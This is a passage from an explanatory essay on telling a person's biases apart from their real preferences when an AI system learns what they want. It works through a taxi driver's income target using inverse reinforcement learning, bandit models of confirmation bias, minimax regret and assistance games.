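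| The driver wants only money and rest | The planner |
| He is close to rational, and his reward can depend on the day's total | The reward |
| Experience removes mistakes, and he has driven for twenty years | The reward |
| A language model can recognise biased choices | Wherever the language model puts it |

The app's advice depends on the answer. As calculated earlier, working nine hours on both days would leave him 30 points worse off if his losses are real, and 90 points better off if a dollar is always worth 1 to him. On those figures, advising this would help him on average if the engineer is less than 75 percent sure that the losses are real.

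She could also look for help that works whether the driver's target is a mistake or a preference. Suppose a taxi firm keeps his takings and pays him a flat $30 an hour. He would reach $240 after eight hours on both days and stop. The firm would take in $160 on the slow day and $320 on the good one, which exactly covers his pay. He would earn the same $240 a day but work 16 hours instead of 18, and his effort would fall from 660 to about 533. He gains about 127 points in either case, provided he keeps looking for passengers while paid by the hour.

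## Collecting evidence that separates bias from preference

The engineer needs more than trip records to find out whether the driver's income target is a mistake. She can change his working conditions, tell him things he doesn't know, or ask him what he wants, and each of these removes a different doubt.

### Changing the conditions

If the engineer already knows how the driver plans, observing him under new conditions can narrow down what he wants. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent on a grid who always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Every move is consistent with a reward at x alone, but also with an additional reward at a second square, y, which the agent passes through whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and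 the agent goes to y. If each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by a fifth, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least 21 percent as much as x, because y is at least seven steps closer and 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

In those simulations, one square was worth 10 points and five others were worth 1 point each. Even the best method that used a single layout misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

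When the experimenter can change anything, Amin and Singh have the agent choose between a state and a gamble, and adjust the odds until the agent switches. The engineer could use a gamble to measure λ without knowing how tiring the driver finds his work. Suppose he has just finished a shift with $240, and she offers him a coin toss that either takes $60 from his earnings or adds a prize. If λ is 3, losing $60 matters as much to him as gaining $180, so he should accept only a prize above $180. A driver who stops at $240 out of habit, and otherwise values every dollar equally, should accept any prize above $60.

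The coin toss therefore separates habit from loss aversion. It doesn't show whether the loss-averse driver is right to dread a shortfall, because he would refuse a toss with a $150 prize whether or not he is right.

### Correcting what he believes

The driver described earlier, who thinks passengers disappear once he has taken $240, would look loss-averse to anyone who assumed he knew the truth. The engineer can test whether this false belief explains why he stops by showing him what other drivers earn in the seventh hour of a good day. If he then starts working past $240, he had been stopping there at least partly because he was misinformed.

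If he doesn't, he may not have believed her, so she should ask for his forecasts before and after. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, studied 1,248 members of an American gym, who on average overestimated how often they would go. Their forecasts barely changed when the researchers showed them their own past attendance, and fell only when the researchers added that members of this gym tend to overestimate. A researcher who had shown them only their past attendance and watched for a change in behaviour could have concluded that false beliefs didn't matter.

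### A bias that looks like a different world

New information may not help someone who misreads evidence. Biechy and colleagues model this with a multi-armed bandit, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success. A taxi driver choosing where to look for passengers is in roughly this position. For each option, the person has a belief about how likely each success rate is. He draws a rate at random from each belief, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates his belief about that option after seeing the result. A biased person follows the same procedure but sometimes misperceives the result. The observer sees which options he picks, but not how they turn out.

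With a static bias, the person perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever he expected. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to him to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues prove that he makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased person whose options actually succeed at the rates ν. Both start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of picking any given option first. The results they perceive then follow the same probabilities, so their beliefs also change with the same probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to every later choice. If u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, for example, options with true success rates of 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent seem to him to succeed 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent of the time.

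No method that uses only the choices can reliably tell these two people apart. Classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 800 choices were right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

But the bias does little harm in that example, because the 60 percent option still looks best and the person will tend to settle on it. The order of the options reverses only if v is larger than u, meaning that he is more likely to see a success when he has failed than when he has succeeded. With u at 0.3 and v at 0.8, a 60 percent option seems to succeed half the time and a 20 percent option 70 percent of the time. An assistant that assumed his choices showed his preferences would then steer him to the worst option. But it is hard to imagine a taxi driver having this kind of bias when he counts his fares.

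Confirmation bias is more realistic and more harmful. In Biechy and colleagues' version, the person notices every success, but the more confident he is in an option, the more often he mistakes its failures for successes. They prove that he may stay with an inferior option forever if he starts out doubting that any alternative is close to perfect. In a simulation of 1,000 choices among four options, the loss from not always picking the best option was 17 times as large for biased people as for unbiased ones.

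### Making an option fail on purpose

An observer who can intervene may be able to expose confirmation bias by making the person's favourite option fail repeatedly. In Biechy and colleagues' main simulation, the person initially expects one option to succeed 83 percent of the time and the other two 33 and 38 percent. After 16 failures in a row, an unbiased person's estimate for the favourite falls to 23 percent, and he will probably switch. A biased person who mistook all 16 failures for successes now expects 95 percent and stays. The observer can then tell from the person's next choice whether he is biased, with 95 percent accuracy.

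This version forces the person to keep choosing the favourite. If he can choose freely and the observer makes the favourite fail only when he picks it, the test takes about 27 rounds. This is easier on unbiased people, who experience 9.6 failures on average instead of 16.1 because they stop choosing the favourite sooner.

The test can't tell someone with a static bias from his unbiased counterpart if he overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0). Forced failures look the same to both, so they still behave identically. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how many would be needed to tell them apart. They also leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

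The test may also miss mild confirmation bias. In the main simulation, the biased people initially misread more than 99.9 percent of the favourite's failures. When they instead noticed about one failure in nine at the start, the free-choice version didn't reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds, although the forced version still did so in 24. Biechy and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the biased user, but it reported at most 35 percent of failures as successes, a much weaker bias than in the simulations. The researchers didn't test any human users.

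Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would drive most real users away. They say nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users, and recommend low-stakes tests with consent and evidence that people can check.

### What carries over to income targets

The argument about different worlds also applies to a driver whose target rests on a false belief. If the driver who thinks passengers disappear late in the day also dismisses every good late trip as a fluke, he behaves like a driver with accurate beliefs in a city where passengers do disappear. The engineer can rule out such a city because she has trip records of what drivers actually earn in late hours, so she is better placed than the observer in the bandit model.

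She also doesn't need to fake any failures. She could pay him a guaranteed minimum to drive a seventh hour on good days, and ask him each time what he expects from the next one. If his forecast is still close to zero after twenty good hours, he is misreading the evidence.

The method doesn't work for a driver who dreads falling short of his target. Everyone in the bandit model wants successes, and a bias can only distort how they see those successes. A driver with λ = 3 who goes home with $180 sees the amount correctly and minds that it is below his target, so the engineer has no fact to show him.

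### Asking him, or letting him choose a rule

To learn from the driver's answers, the engineer needs to know how he arrives at them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies how people compare two short clips of behaviour. It proposes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one in which the decisions were closer to the best available, whereas most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before the crash, while the scrape lowers the second clip's total. The second clip has less regret because the driving is better.

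The regret model predicted real people's comparisons better than the usual model did. Knox and colleagues also prove that if people compare by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function whose best behaviour is also best under the person's true reward. The usual model doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose the engineer shows the driver two evenings. In one he goes home with $240. In the other he stays out another hour and happens to get a $70 airport fare. If he prefers the second, he may like the $70 or think that staying out was the wiser decision. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful for a driver who never noticed that his target costs him $60.

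A binding choice gives a driver more reason to think carefully, but people make poor binding choices too. Carrera and colleagues offered gym members either $80 outright or $80 only if they went at least a certain number of times in four weeks. When the threshold was 12 visits, 49 percent chose the conditional payment, apparently to make themselves go. But for each threshold, 27 to 34 percent of members chose a payment that depended on going fewer times than that. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Carrera and colleagues think many members were misjudging the offers, and estimate that the contracts for more visits left the people who took them $8 to $19 worse off on average.

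If the driver binds himself to a $240 target, that is some evidence that he wants it, but he could be wrong about whether it will suit him. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment with people on low incomes, savers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55 percent defaulted.

### A test for the invented driver

The engineer could combine these methods, with the driver's consent.

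1. She asks him what he expects to earn in the hour after he reaches $240 on a good day, and over two days on each schedule.
2. She shows him the real figures, including what each schedule earns over two days. She asks for his forecasts again and watches his hours for two weeks.
3. Before he knows what the coming days will pay, he chooses a binding rule. The garage will take the cab back either when he reaches $240 or after nine hours. She asks twice, a few days apart, with the options in the opposite order, to see whether he answers consistently. She charges nothing for either rule, because Angrist and colleagues found that many drivers turned down leases that would have paid off.
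4. He follows his chosen rule in three weeks out of four, picked at random, and the other rule in the remaining week. His choice therefore matters, but he also experiences the alternative.
5. He rates each day from 0 to 10 in the evening. When the rules end, she watches which schedule he goes back to.

Suppose the driver's ratings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, and going home with $180 instead of $240 lowers his rating by 1 point. The engineer would need about 170 slow days in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. If half the driver's days are slow, that is well over a year's work. Fifty drivers could supply as many slow days in two weeks, but only the average effect would be clear, and some drivers might mind a shortfall much more than others.

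| Result | What it supports | What the engineer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| His forecasts improve and he works longer on good days | He was mistaken about his earnings | His informed choices count for more than his earlier ones |
| He chooses nine hours, keeps to it afterwards and rates his days no lower | The target was a habit | His new judgement is better than his old one, and he isn't just trying to please her |
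| He knows the figures, chooses the target and rates $180 days much lower | Falling short really hurts him | His feelings about a single day should count |
| He chooses nine hours but goes back to the target afterwards | He lacks self-control, or the plan left out something he cares about | Either his plans or his later actions have more authority |
| He chooses the target but rates his days just as highly without it | He mispredicts his feelings, or wants something other than pleasant evenings | Either his choices or his ratings decide what is good for him |

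No further trial could settle the last column, which depends on the criteria for welfare discussed earlier. The test still helps because it replaces a general question about income targets with a narrower one about this driver. In the third row, for example, we no longer have to ask whether he knows about the $60.

### Help that works on every reading

The engineer may not need to know which reading is right. Skalse and Abate point out that ambiguity about a reward matters only if it affects the reward's intended use. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, look for help that is at least as good as the alternatives under every preference that still fits a person's choices.

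One of their examples is a shopper who looks at the second page of search results only if nothing on the first page is available. Her choices from one arrangement of four products are consistent with six possible rankings. Her choices from a second arrangement narrow these to four, all with the same two products at the top. The website should put those two on the first page, even without knowing which she likes better. Another shopper is satisfied with either of her two favourite products and takes whichever she sees first, so no number of observations will show which order would be best for her.

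For the taxi driver, the flat $30 an hour described in the previous section passes this test.

### Comparing regrets when no option is safe

If no firm offers him a flat rate, the engineer has to recommend a schedule that could turn out to be wrong. She can keep all three readings from the welfare section and calculate the regret of each schedule, which is how much worse it is than the best schedule under that reading. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of regret as the compensation someone would owe for a wrong decision. The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

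min over a of max over r of [max over a′ of U_r(a′) − U_r(a)]

Here a and a′ are possible actions, r is a reading, and U_r(a) is the value of a under r. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same formula to a set of candidate rewards. The table uses the driver's earlier effort costs and his 12-hour lease.

| Hours on the slow and good days | Shortfalls really hurt | A dollar is always worth 3 | A dollar is always worth 1 | Largest regret |
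|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 6 (the target) | 0 | 420 | 240 | 420 |
| 9 and 9 | 30 | 210 | 150 | 210 |
| 12 and 12 | 60 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0 and 6 | 240 | 660 | 0 | 660 |

Of these four schedules, nine hours a day has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the best schedule under any reading. A schedule outside the four, with eight hours on the slow day and ten on the good one, cuts the maximum regret to about 153.

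In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend this kind of worst-case reasoning for learned rewards in general. They observe that most existing methods pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. They would instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss and report that loss. If it is too large, the system needs more evidence before it acts. The driver's table also shows which evidence would help most. If the test ruled out the reading on which a dollar is always worth 3, the largest regret from working nine hours a day would fall from 210 to 150.

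Using the rule requires further value judgements. An engineer who refused to risk making the driver worse off than he is now would leave his target alone, because every other schedule in the table hurts him under at least one reading. Comparing the numbers also requires a common unit, which his behaviour doesn't supply. The table measures everything against effort. If it used dollars instead, the regrets in the middle column would be a third as large, though nine hours a day would still be the best of the four schedules.

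The minimax rule also leaves out how likely each reading is. Opocher notes that critics of the approach object that its worst cases are often implausible. If the engineer can defend a probability for each reading, she should use those probabilities to compare average outcomes. She can use the minimax rule only because she has already cut the list to three readings, since no choice is safe when any reward is possible.

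Sometimes the rule favours randomising. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies policymakers who must choose between a new policy and the status quo when the data can't show which is better, and looks for rules that randomise as little as possible. Suppose the engineer is choosing only between the target and nine hours, and has ruled out the reading on which a dollar is always worth 3. The largest regret is 30 for nine hours and 90 for the target. If she recommends nine hours to a random three-quarters of drivers and the target to the rest, the expected regret is 22.5 under either remaining reading. Random advice would also create the comparison groups she needs to learn more.

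### Assistants that stay unsure

An assistant can keep learning what a person wants while helping them. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Earlier studies mostly allowed about ten possible rewards or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles around 10⁴⁰⁰. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helping to build a shape from blocks updates its belief about the intended shape after each human move. How far the belief should shift depends on how the robot expects a person with each goal to behave, so the assumed planner matters as much here as in inverse reinforcement learning.

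The assistant can also be unsure about the planner. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the human's type includes both tastes and a degree of rationality, and the assistant can act at once or defer to the human. The robot in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) chooses its next move by weighing every model of the person on its list, not just the most likely one. Committing to a single wrong model can be worse than learning nothing from the person's behaviour, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* for models that treat a systematically biased person as merely noisy. With the right model of the bias, a biased person's behaviour can reveal more than a rational person's would.

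None of this distinguishes a driver who dreads a shortfall from one who wrongly acts as if he does, so the assistant should be easy to overrule. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that simply follows orders. They also studied robots that are wrong about how rational people are or which things people care about, and suggest erring on the side of obedience.

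Mistaken advice does less harm if the driver can easily reverse it. Suppose the app suggests nine hours a day for two working weeks, half of them slow days. If shortfalls really hurt him, he loses 150 points over the trial and can then go back to his target. If a dollar is always worth 1 and he stays with nine hours for a year of 250 working days, he gains 11,250. The same advice would be much riskier if he had to sign a year's contract for fixed shifts. Even the short trial could do lasting harm if he relies on the target for self-control and can't return to it afterward.

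The engineer should also show the driver the assumption behind the advice, because he knows more than she does about whether it is true. Next to the suggestion, the app could display: "This earns you $60 more over two days. It assumes you won't much mind going home with $180 on a slow day."
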